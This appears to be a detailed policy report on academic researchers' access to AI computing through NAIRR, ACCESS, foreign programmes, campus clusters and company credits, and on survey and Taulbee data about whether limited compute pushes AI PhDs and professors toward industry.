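The National AI Research Resource pilot received more than 150 requests after its first call, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (Antypas, 2024), by Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's computing infrastructure office. *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center* (Dillon, 2024) reported that NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. By April 2025 the pilot had received over 600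 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025).

A success rate of nearly 60 percent is three times NSF's rate for grants, but it does not show that supply nearly met demand, because approved requests may not receive the full amount. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a good request exceeds what a machine has free, staff move it elsewhere and meet the need as far as they can. The rate also leaves out people who did not apply because they expected to get too little. Those who do apply are not the poorest researchers, since Antypas noted that they had funding from 11 federal agencies and from foundations.

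*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states after two and a half years. That is about 360 a year, including people who wanted computing for a course. By comparison, NSF made about 5,800 research grants in 2025.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) estimated that the computers in the early pilot had the capacity of roughly 5,000 H100s, but AI projects got only part of their time, about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. CSET estimated that this time amounted to 3.2 × 10^24 operations, assuming full use of the hardware. All the projects together therefore had about a thirtieth of the computing needed for one frontier training run of 10^26 operations.

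Supply has grown since, and the January 2026 slides list 1,360 H100-generation chips on five public systems. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has the most, with 608, followed by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, with 456. Scientists outside AI also use these machines. The total is about three and a half times the size of Harvard's cluster, for a country with well over a hundred research universities. That is enough for many small experiments and for research on finished open-weight models, but a single group could not expect to use all of it for a month.

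### NAIRR's status and money

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme. In September 2026 the agency gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The centre will build a single website for requests, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines.

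The operations centre's funding comes to $7 million a year, which pays for coordination but not for a large stock of chips. In 2023 the federal task force that designed NAIRR proposed $2.6 billion over six years. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had still not authorised a full-scale version when NSF put the centre out to bid. NAIRR therefore now has a permanent office, but its supply of computing depends on yearly budgets and gifts. NSF's 2027 request includes support for moving NAIRR past the pilot stage. It also includes $81 million for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, a separate project that will serve every science. Antypas gave that facility's total cost as about $457 million and expected it to open in fiscal 2027.

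### ACCESS and the programmes abroad

ACCESS, an older NSF program related to NAIRR, gives researchers in any field time on many of the same machines. ACCESS (2026) accepts requests in four sizes. The smallest requires only an abstract, and the largest requires a ten-page proposal reviewed by a panel. Staff approve most requests within a day. Applicants do not need a grant, which makes ACCESS the easiest way for a new professor or a student with a supportive adviser to get computing time. But the heaviest users are at the best-funded universities. From 2014 to 2023, people at R1 universities, the top research category in the US classification, made up 71 percent of users of these national resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

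The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs the country's one yearly competition for large computing allocations. The Alliance (2025) reports that applications rose from 366 in 2016 to 702 in 2025. It scales each request for ordinary processors by review score and size, so successful applicants may get much less than they asked for. GPUs are scarcer, and around 2023 the system could meet only about a fifth of the demand for them.

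Britain's AI Research Resource started with two machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers apply to the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation, for free GPU-hours and, as with NAIRR, get no cash. Isambard-AI alone has four times as many recent Nvidia chips as the five American systems on NAIRR's list. In August 2024 a new government shelved £500 million of planned spending on the resource, but in January 2025 it promised to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

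The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. Researchers in participating countries can apply for time, which is free for open research if they publish the results. Experts review large requests. Since 2025 EuroHPC has also set up "AI factories", which give priority on part of the capacity to start-ups and small companies, some of which want to hire academics.

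### Clusters that universities own

The H100 clusters at Harvard and Princeton, and a larger one of 600 chips at the University of Texas at Austin, put those universities among the best equipped in the world in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers can use a campus cluster without going through a national review panel or facing a 12-month limit, but access usually depends on local rules. On many campuses, research groups that paid for part of a cluster get priority on it and everyone else waits for idle time, including new assistant professors without grants.

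ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that NSF paid $5.3 million for an expansion in San Diego, which covered 136 H100s, storage and two years of support. If the chips were never idle, that would be about $2.20 per GPU-hour, close to the rental price assumed above. In practice they are sometimes idle, so the hourly cost is higher.

At the same price per chip, a cluster of Harvard's size would cost about $15 million. Allen and Taufer found that among 146 R1 universities in fiscal 2024, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states helped by EPSCoR, a federal programme for states that win little research money, and $14.9 million elsewhere. The cluster would cost a typical department in an EPSCoR state about two and a half years of its entire research spending.

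Powering and cooling AI hardware may be harder for universities than buying it. A rack of current AI hardware draws 60 to 100 kilowatts, and most university machine rooms were built for racks drawing 5 to 15, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026). One new rack can therefore need as much power as four to twenty old ones, plus liquid cooling that the building may not have. The article is an opinion piece by Steven Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University, who has an interest in seeing such projects funded, but his point about power is an engineering one.

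### Gifts and credits from companies

Company contributions are a large part of NAIRR. In January 2026 these included cloud computing from Microsoft, access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and specialised hardware from Cerebras. Brooks (2025) reported in *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation* that the cloud company Voltage Park was donating a million hours of computing. If each is an hour on one H100, the donation is up to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, more than CSET's figure for all the computing AI projects received in the early pilot.

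A gift of that size shows that companies could transform academic computing with relatively small contributions, but they could also easily stop contributing. The same January slides list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Because the companies contribute voluntarily, a student who relies on their credits for a thesis is not entitled to more.

Providers sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, which matters for independence because a researcher who wants to study a company's weaknesses might be asking that company for the resources to do it. NAIRR applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, but a researcher who needs OpenAI's models has to accept OpenAI's involvement. Credits also limit the work to what the provider sells, which for a closed model is access to its outputs but not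 its weights.

In its 2027 budget request, NSF plans to seek co-funding for GRFP fellowships from companies that would benefit from students doing "sponsored research apprenticeships". The fellowship has attracted students because it lets them choose their own topic and adviser. Company sponsorship may reduce that freedom, though NSF has not set out the terms.

### Does public computing keep researchers in universities?

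Nobody has shown that public computing keeps researchers in academia. The official accounts of these programmes count users and list projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students and describes work on crop pests, cancer treatment and the security of AI coding tools. It does not follow participants' careers or compare them with those of people who went without. Antypas listed longer-term assessment among the things a full NAIRR would still need. The material described above on ACCESS, the Canadian competition, the British resource and EuroHPC does not measure an effect on who stays in academia either.

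Goodman writes in his article, "Researchers follow infrastructure." He supports this causal claim with the example of a job candidate who asks about computing at an interview, but gives no figures on hiring or departures. Good candidates plausibly do ask, but that doesn't show that the answer changes where they go. A university that can afford a cluster can usually also afford higher salaries, which could also attract researchers.

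NAIRR could provide a better test. Reviewers approved about 350 of its first 600 requests. Applicants who narrowly succeeded probably resemble those who narrowly failed, so an evaluator could compare where the two groups worked three years later. The test would understate the value of compute if the unsuccessful applicants found GPUs elsewhere, and it would miss people who left for a company before NAIRR existed. Still, it needs only employment records and the existing review scores.

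Some public programmes do not aim to keep researchers in universities. NSF also funds Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, where more than 2,000 students a year work on problems that member companies help to choose. According to NSF's 2027 budget request, those companies hire about 30 percent of the students when they finish their training. The agency presents this as a benefit, though the same students would count as losses in a tally of departures from academia.

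## What researchers say about computing access and careers

More computing could keep people in universities only by changing what researchers can do or where they want to work. Several groups have surveyed researchers about one or the other, and in 2022 CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, asked the same people about both.

### How many GPUs a researcher has

Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). They ran the survey in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, by emailing members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, and posting the link on Twitter. In 17 days, 312 people replied, about a quarter of them from companies.

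Of the 229 respondents who estimated how many GPUs they had, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Together, 87.8 percent of these respondents had 9.7 percent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, but that share depends on a few people's answers. At least one person reported 3,000 GPUs, and without that answer the share would be about 13 percent. The average for the 87.8 percent, roughly five GPUs each, is less sensitive to such answers.

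Lee and colleagues also wrote that they found no evidence of significantly more compute in industry than in academia, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. A rank-based test did find a difference among the five job groups, and people at large companies reported the most GPUs. The follow-up tests compared the groups' averages two at a time, and a few enormous answers make an average so noisy that even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

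The usual source on academics' access to computing today is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world. About 60 percent of them were PhD students. The survey was open for three weeks in April 2024 and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels shared by several universities. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s.

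Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, largely because of its price. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve the same machine from Amazon for five years. Buying is cheaper for a university that expects to keep its chips busy, but its researchers then have to queue. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines. At 41 percent of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limited the size of experiments to what one machine could handle.

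Access to computing varied widely between places. An American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which are gaming graphics cards. A Swiss respondent expected that Swiss universities would share 10,000 H100s.

The survey had 50 respondents, so the 85 percent figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way even if they had been a random sample, which they were not. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. This result is more likely to be biased than the GPU counts, because people who are unhappy with their computing have more reason to fill in a survey about it.

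*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check on Khandelwal's results. Between September and December 2024, the team recruited 229 first authors through university mailing lists and social media, paying a $20 gift card for each response. Respondents described 312 papers, nearly nine in ten of them from universities. (The numbers 229 and 312 also appear in the NLP survey, by coincidence.) Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and one to four was the most common range in every year from 2022 to 2024. People who are paid to respond don't need a grievance to take part, so it is reassuring that they reported much the same numbers as Khandelwal's volunteers.

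Their survey, though, measures only the computing used for finished papers, so it misses ideas that students gave up for lack of chips. Published papers are an even worse guide. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with what the authors told them, and found that the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the final version.

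These numbers are old for such a fast-moving field. As late as November 2026, Allen and Taufer cited the April 2024 survey for academic access and called for new surveys of the computing community. Between the summer of 2021 and the end of 2024, the typical researcher in these surveys stayed at a single-digit number of GPUs. Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year implies that frontier training runs grew about 200-fold over the same period. Each chip also became faster, but only two or three times faster per generation.

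### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what academics could do with such hardware, since many assume that academics can't pretrain models at all. They estimated how long it would take to train nine well-known models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on one to eight chips of four kinds, without training any of them to the end. For each combination, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in the chips' memory, timed a few training steps, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe.

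The team first did this with default settings, then with optimizations that leave the training recipe unchanged. Some make the arithmetic faster. Others save memory, for instance by splitting the model across chips or by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Saving memory normally slows training, but it can also make room for larger batches, which speed it up. The team therefore tried different combinations and kept the fastest for each model and set of chips. On average, training ran 4.3 times as fast as with the defaults.

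The table gives the optimised times for Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the full training details. The prices are for complete machines in September 2024.

| Pythia model (parameters) | 4 RTX 3090s, about $13,000 | 4 A100s, about $85,000 | 8 H100s, about $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
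| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

Training the one-billion-parameter Pythia originally took three days on 64 GPUs. On four A100s the same job would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best ones. A well-equipped student could manage the 18-day run. Hao and colleagues found that the median project lasted 123 days, so the run would take up about a seventh of that time.

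At 18 days a run, the 60-run comparison discussed earlier would take almost three years, compared with about six months for the 160-million-parameter model. So an academic with four good GPUs can study pretraining carefully on very small models, or train a one-billion-parameter model once or twice. It is unclear whether results from the smallest models still hold for large ones.

The table may be optimistic. Newer models train on far more text. OLMo-1B, another open model, has about as many parameters as the one-billion-parameter Pythia but trained on ten times as much text, which would take half a year on four A100s at the same speed. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia needs only about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a seven-thousandth of a frontier training run of 10^26 operations.

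The faster times also depend on knowing which settings to choose. There were up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, and the best was 2.3 times as fast as the median, which was slower than using none of the methods. Companies have engineers who know which settings to use, while a PhD student generally has to work this out alone, though Khandelwal and colleagues have released software that does the search in a few hours.

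### Whether the shortage limits their research

Most AI researchers in the United States who answered a CSET survey did not name computing as their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full method. CSET gathered the addresses of 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, then added 3,894 people in AI jobs at companies. Between late spring and July 2022, it received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from under 2 percent of the addresses. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

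Each respondent described the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said that talent or specialised skill was very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If the budget for their current project doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Researchers abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of chips. Seventy-six percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little computing, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

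More surprisingly, academics reported about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project, though they spent less money. The choice of unit may partly explain this. An A100 does more than four times as many operations an hour as an RTX 3090, so two people can report equal hours but do very different amounts of training. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may be using cheaper chips, but they prefer GPU-hours to spending as a measure because more people could answer in that unit and because a researcher on a university cluster may truthfully report spending nothing.

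In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two members of the team said they thought concern was low because academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that don't need much. One respondent who had done this wrote that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in such areas.

That explanation seems right. If academics have adapted, a shortage of GPUs gives most of them little reason to leave. But the shortage may still have done harm, since a survey of people who have settled into problems that need little compute won't show which problems they gave up because they need more. Established professors may have adapted, but that doesn't help a new student who wants to study how large models learn. Gelles and Kinoshita themselves told AIhub that the next set of researchers might benefit from more compute.

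Out of five kinds of government help, 325 respondents said grants would be useful to them and 268 said computing. Several explained that money lets researchers decide for themselves what they need. NAIRR was still a proposal at the time of the survey. It now provides computing, the second most popular option, but no cash.

### What AI PhD graduates wanted from a job

In an earlier CSET report, *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed people who had written AI dissertations at 20 top-ranked US universities, most of them between 2014 and 2018. They found email addresses for 2,325 graduates and received 254 complete responses between November 2019 and January 2020, a response rate of 11 percent.

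In the survey's best-known result, 80 percent of respondents said American academia was among the careers that had interested them most when they started the PhD, and 60 percent said the same of the American private sector. They could pick up to three careers. The summary at the front of the report wrongly describes these answers as plans for after the PhD. Most respondents were recalling what they had wanted some seven to twelve years before, around the time of AlexNet or earlier, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of what they wanted when they graduated.

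The question about future jobs is more useful. Seventy-five percent of respondents would consider a job in academia and 68 percent would consider one at a large company, so many would consider both.

Between 64 and 70 percent called each of four job features extremely important: room to grow, good colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and freedom to pursue their own research interests. Location and salary came next. Access to compute and data was among the least important, along with family considerations, though a majority called every feature at least somewhat important.

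Respondents also rated typical jobs in different sectors, with about a hundred people rating each. Academic jobs scored best for colleagues, technical problems and research freedom, and respondents rated them unattractive only on pay. Jobs at large companies scored best for pay and for access to compute and data. Judging by these answers, the graduates saw the computing gap but cared more about things that universities offered.

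I would be wary of concluding that compute did not matter to them, because the features overlap. Someone who wants to pursue their own research interests may need many GPUs to do it, and would still tick "research interests" before "compute". The survey also predates the large language models that made the shortage of compute so visible.

Among the international graduates working in the United States, 61 percent listed salary and benefits among their top considerations in choosing a first job, compared with 41 percent of US citizens. Immigration was a top consideration for 44 percent of the international graduates and for none of the US citizens. This fits the suggestion that visa rules, as well as computing, influence who stays at a university and for how long.

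Academics were also more likely to answer. They made up 54 percent of the sample, but when CSET coded the CVs of graduates from the same programmes, it found only 34 percent in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. Respondents tended to favour the sector they already worked in, so the sample makes academia look more popular than it was. This bias is largest if every academic in the sample would consider an academic job. In that case, about 46 percent of the others would too, and reweighting academics to 34 percent of the sample lowers the share open to an academic job from 75 percent to about 64 percent, still a clear majority.

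### Newer surveys of students and AI workers

A more recent survey of what AI PhD students want is hard to find. The large surveys of 2025 cover every field, so computing students are a small share of the respondents.

Nature surveyed 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries in June and July 2025, all of them volunteers. They still preferred academic careers, and 75 percent were satisfied with their doctorates, up from 62 percent in 2022. The University of California (2025) invited about 60,000 master's, doctoral and professional students to take a survey that spring, and 22 percent completed it. According to the university's summary, respondents had a greater sense of direction than in earlier years but were less optimistic about their prospects. Neither result is specific to machine learning, where job offers outside academia are far better than in history or ecology.

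The AI company G42 commissioned a survey of 750 AI professionals in the United States in November and December 2024 (IT Brew, 2025). Seventy percent said job security was very important to their long-term satisfaction, 68 percent said the same of a competitive salary, and 67 percent of work–life balance. The respondents already had jobs in AI, and G42 wanted to learn how to recruit them. Universities can offer job security through tenure, but only to researchers who get it.

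The closest evidence on professors is *Why Do Faculty Leave or Stay?*, a 2021–22 survey of American faculty in all fields by COACHE, a research group at Harvard. Salary was the strongest reason to leave, named by 33 percent, while 18 percent named it as a reason to stay.

CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* concluded that a growing share of PhD graduates was going to companies, but that many were still interested in academic work. A loss of interest in academic careers therefore probably does not explain the move to industry. A shortage of university posts is an obvious possible explanation.

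### Asking about compute and leaving together

CSET's 2022 survey is the only one here that covers both computing access and careers with the same respondents. CSET reported that most academics did not cite compute as a major factor that could cause them to leave for industry, even though they said more often than industry researchers that their needs were outgrowing their access.

This survey is the most direct evidence against the popular claim, but it has three weaknesses. The academic respondents were all still academics, so anyone who had already left over computing was either in the industry sample or not in the survey at all. The survey also closed four months before ChatGPT came out. Finally, it asked what could make someone leave, and answering that question has no consequences, unlike deciding whether to accept a real offer.

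Universities could lose much of their expertise in training models even if most academics say that computing is not a major factor in their career decisions. This would happen if, to take a hypothetical figure, one academic in ten left for better computing and those were the people who train models.

Some survey evidence suggests that computing needs lead researchers to leave academia. Gelles and colleagues found that the more compute people used, the more likely they were to call it an important factor in leaving. Heavy users in academia were also the most worried of any group about having enough in future. These findings are consistent with that explanation, but heavy users also tend to get the best-paid offers, and the survey can't separate the effect of compute from that of pay.

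### Who answers, and what they do later

None of these surveys comes close to the coverage of the official counts. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) notes that the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which goes to new PhDs in the United States, has always had response rates above 90 percent, and that the Taulbee Survey averages 73 percent of US departments. The CSET surveys had response rates of 11 percent and under 2 percent. The surveys by Lee, Khandelwal and Hao have no known response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

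A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Researchers short of GPUs have a motive to answer, which would probably exaggerate the shortage. But survey links shared on Twitter and in Slack channels mostly reach well-connected departments and miss places like the college with four gaming chips, which would probably understate it. The agreement on about four GPUs is therefore fairly good evidence for people who train or adapt models at research universities, but poor evidence for anyone else.

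A different problem with the career answers is that people don't always do what they say they want. Many of the graduates who remembered wanting an academic career ended up in companies, as did many new PhDs generally, according to yearly department counts. The graduates may still have been right about what they wanted, since they could name several careers and professorships aren't always available.

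A better study would ask students early in the PhD how many GPUs they can use and what job they hope for, then look up where they work five years later. Comparing students who began with similar hopes but different access to computing would be much fairer than any comparison available now. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, which nearly every new PhD in the United States fills in, could collect some of this data by adding a question or two about computing.

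## Where new PhDs and professors go: the yearly department survey

Departments usually know where their PhD graduates ended up. The main count for computing is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends each autumn to the departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs in the subject. The AI Index uses this survey for its figures on the first jobs of new AI PhDs.

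### Who answers, and for which year

Departments fill in the questionnaire for the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, and their graduates never see it. In each department, a staff liaison passes the parts to whoever keeps the records. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covers PhDs who graduated in the academic year 2024–25 and students who started in 2025–26. It invited 226 departments and schools, and 141 replied, all but eight of them in the United States.

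The survey's response rate rose from 50 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025, but only because the association invited fewer departments, 226 instead of 314. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141, the lowest since at least 2020.

If a department that sends most of its PhDs to companies skips a year, the reported national share going to industry drops even if graduates' choices haven't changed. Until 2025 the association added up the replies it received each year. It now bases most of its trends on a steady cohort of departments that reported the relevant numbers every year from 2020 to 2025. There are 63 of these for PhD students and 89 for faculty. Large departments reply more reliably than small ones, so those with more than 100 faculty make up 24 percent of the PhD cohort, compared with 15 percent of all the departments that answered in 2025.

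### New AI PhDs

The AI Index counts new PhDs who specialized in AI and took a first job in industry, academia or government. The table gives selected years for the United States and Canada combined. The government column is the total minus industry and academia.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% |
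| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

From 2010 to 2022 the yearly total grew by 208 people, and industry accounted for 204 of that increase. Universities hired about as many new AI PhDs at the end of that period as at the start. From 2022 to 2024 the total grew by another 80, with increases of 66 in academia, 8 in industry and 6 in government.

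The share of new AI PhDs going to industry fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, while the number stayed at about 280. For the share to hold steady, industry would have had to hire about 342 of the 2024 graduates, 54 more than it did. A chapter highlight in the 2026 AI Index incorrectly states that the share "has stayed flat" since 2022. A few pages later, the report gives the fall correctly, but the same passage describes the academic share as "nearly doubling". The number of people going to academia did nearly double, from 79 to 145, but their share rose by about half, from 22 to 33 percent.

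Stanford HAI's chart of percentages shows industry's share in 2024 as 62.75 percent instead of 65. Both figures are right, but the lower one divides the same 288 people by 459, a total that also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

The fall in industry's share may have been less sharp than it looks, for two reasons. First, the number of departments replying dropped from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, and the AI series probably includes whichever ones replied each year, as the association's older reports did. Second, 2022 was an unusual starting year. Many universities froze hiring in 2020 and 2021 while technology companies expanded very fast, and the National Academies advise against drawing strong conclusions from employment data for 2021 to 2023. Industry's share fell by 12 points measured from 2022, but by 7 points measured from 2019.

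Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. They do challenge the claim that a shrinking share of each year's graduates goes to universities, but they don't cover professors who resign, and they end with the 2023–24 graduates.

### All computing PhDs, and the 578 nobody could place

The data for computing as a whole run one year longer, to 2025, when industry's share rose again. In the steady cohort, industry's share of US PhDs with a known destination was 63.1 percent in 2022, 60.0 percent in 2023, 54.8 percent in 2024 and 61.4 percent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Academia's share peaked at 40.1 percent in 2024 and fell to 33.1 percent in 2025. Industry's 2025 share was one percentage point above its 2020 share of 60.4 percent.

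The AI Index found a shift towards universities among AI graduates. Among computing graduates generally, that shift lasted two years. It may have ended for AI graduates too, since AI is the largest specialty among new computing PhDs and companies were competing hard for AI specialists in 2025.

All these percentages leave out graduates whose destinations are unknown. In 2025 the responding US departments awarded 2,093 PhDs. Of those graduates, 935 went into industry, 488 into academia, 44 into government and 37 into self-employment or other work, and 11 were reported as unemployed. The other 578, or 28 percent, had no known destination. Industry's share is 61.7 percent of the known cases. As a share of all graduates, it would be 45 percent if none of the 578 had joined a company and 72 percent if all of them had.

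Neither extreme is likely, but the range between them is much wider than the changes people argue about. If only 37 percent of the missing graduates went to companies, industry's overall share in 2025 would be 54.8 percent, the same as the published figure for 2024, and there would be no rebound. The 2024 figure also has missing cases, which could push it either way. Departments can probably track graduates who stay in academia more easily, since university staff pages are public and advisers write letters for postdocs. If so, the true industry share is above 61.7 percent.

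In Canada the gap is larger still. The eight departments there awarded 140 PhDs and could not place 66 of them.

### A check against the graduates' own answers

Graduates themselves fill in the Survey of Earned Doctorates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistics office, runs it for US universities only. The survey records graduates' definite plans at about the time of graduation and, unlike the Taulbee Survey, counts postdocs separately from other jobs.

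In 2024, 19.6 percent of new computing PhDs had a definite postdoc and 56.5 percent had a definite job, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. Of those jobs, 63.0 percent were in industry and 30.3 percent in academia. Multiplying the share with jobs by each sector's share gives the percentages below, which are of all graduates who answered. The 2023 percentages are calculated the same way from figures that the National Academies cite.

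| Plan at graduation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Job in industry | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| University or college job, not a postdoc | 13.8 | 17.1 |
| Postdoc | 16.0 | 19.6 |
| Other job | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Nothing definite | 22.0 | 23.9 |

Industry's share of the people with definite plans was 55 percent in 2023 and 47 percent in 2024, compared with 60 and 55 percent in the Taulbee cohort. The Taulbee figures are higher partly because universities hire on a fixed calendar, and a graduate who is still looking in June may well have joined a company by autumn, when departments start to fill in the Taulbee questionnaire. Both surveys show a decline, which is decent evidence that industry's share really did fall in 2024, because the two surveys have different respondents and different gaps.

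In the federal figures, the academic share, counting postdocs, rose from 29.8 to 36.7 percent in a year, and postdocs account for 3.6 of those 6.9 points. A few postdocs work at government laboratories or companies, so this slightly overstates the university share. The Taulbee table has no separate heading for postdocs, so departments have to enter university postdocs under academia. If AI graduates behaved like the rest of computing, roughly half of the 66 extra people in the AI Index's academic column took temporary postdoc positions.

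A postdoc can still lead to a professorship, and in computing it increasingly does. Departments reported the previous positions of 218 new assistant professors in 2025. Of these, 82 came from a recent postdoc and about 37 straight from a PhD. But the survey records only a graduate's first job, so someone who starts a two-year postdoc in 2024 and joins a frontier lab in 2026 will remain counted as having gone into academia.

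In 2023, 22.3 percent of graduates' definite jobs were academic, and 62.1 percent of those jobs were on the tenure track. About 175 of the 2,037 graduates, or one in twelve, took tenure-track jobs.

The swing back to universities extended beyond AI and computing. NCSES found that between 2023 and 2024 the academic share of new PhDs' jobs rose in every science and engineering field except psychology, including by 12 points in mathematics and statistics and by 8 in biology. Industry's share had been falling in every field since at least 2022, and the proportion of graduates with any definite plan dropped in all of the science and engineering fields in 2024. The more likely explanation is that companies were hiring fewer PhDs of all kinds, and graduates took the university posts and postdocs that were available. Easier access to GPUs at universities would not explain the rise in biology. The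 2025 edition of the federal survey, which NCSES scheduled for 25 September 2026, can confirm or contradict the Taulbee rebound.

### Most of the shift came before large models

The federal series goes back further than the AI Index's. It shows that the share of new computing PhDs taking academic jobs had mostly fallen by 2013, which weakens the case that compute drove the decline. In 2004, 206 of the 391 new PhDs with a job lined up in the United States, not counting postdocs, were going to a university or college (53 percent), according to notes to the NCSES report. The share was 23.6 percent in 2013, 21.6 percent in 2023 and 28 percent (378 of 1,372) in 2024.

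Nearly all of the fall happened before 2013, and academics were not priced out of frontier training runs in those years. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, needed only two GPUs. Some of the fall reflects an unusual starting point, since 2004 came soon after the dot-com crash, when companies wanted few computer scientists. NCSES also changed the wording of its question about plans in 2017 and its list of fields in 2021, so comparisons across those years are approximate, but neither change could explain the difference between 24 and 53 percent.

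New AI PhDs followed a few years later. The share going to industry rose from 49 percent in 2010 to 63 percent in 2015 and 77 percent in 2022, so about half of the rise came by 2015. Companies were already hiring for deep learning by then, and compute may explain more of the rise after 2015 than before it.

The number of new PhDs taking university jobs fell from 206 in 2004 to 184 in 2013, then rose to 299 in 2023 and 378 in 2024, according to federal figures that the National Academies and NCSES report. Over the whole period, the number of graduates grew much faster than the number of posts. In the 2025 Taulbee Survey, the responding departments awarded 2,198 PhDs and tried to fill 388 assistant professorships. Even if every one of those posts had gone to a new graduate, 82 percent of the graduates would have needed to find something else, and about a third of the new assistant professors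 actually moved from another university. The survey leaves out colleges that grant no PhDs, but they would have to hire on a huge scale to change this balance much.

### Students who leave without the degree

The Taulbee data on where PhDs go cover only people who received the degree. A student who quits in the third year to join a start-up is not counted, and very high pay for young engineers might cause this kind of departure.

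The size of the omission is unknown, but a hypothetical rate shows that it could matter. The steady cohort had 10,056 computer-science doctoral students and awarded 1,351 doctorates in 2025. If 3 percent of the students, about 300 people, had left for companies that year without finishing, adding them to both the companies' hires and the total would raise industry's share from 61 to about 68 percent, a change the survey would not have shown.

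### Professors who left, and where they went

The number of professors had been growing before 2025. In the steady cohort, assistant professors increased from 915 in 2020 to 1,100 in 2025 and associate professors from 724 to 908, while full professors stayed at about 1,310. But in the last year all three ranks shrank, which had not happened in any other year since 2020. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports falls of 6.6 percent for assistant professors, 1.1 percent for associate professors and 5.4 percent for full professors. These percentages imply that the cohort lost about 160 of its roughly 3,480 tenure-track and tenured professors.

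Departments also gave a main reason for each departure. The 109 that answered this question reported 267 losses.

| Reason | Faculty |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Took an academic post elsewhere | 101 |
| Other | 21 |
| Took a non-academic post | 20 |
| Switched to part time | 11 |
| Died | 5 |
| Unknown | 4 |

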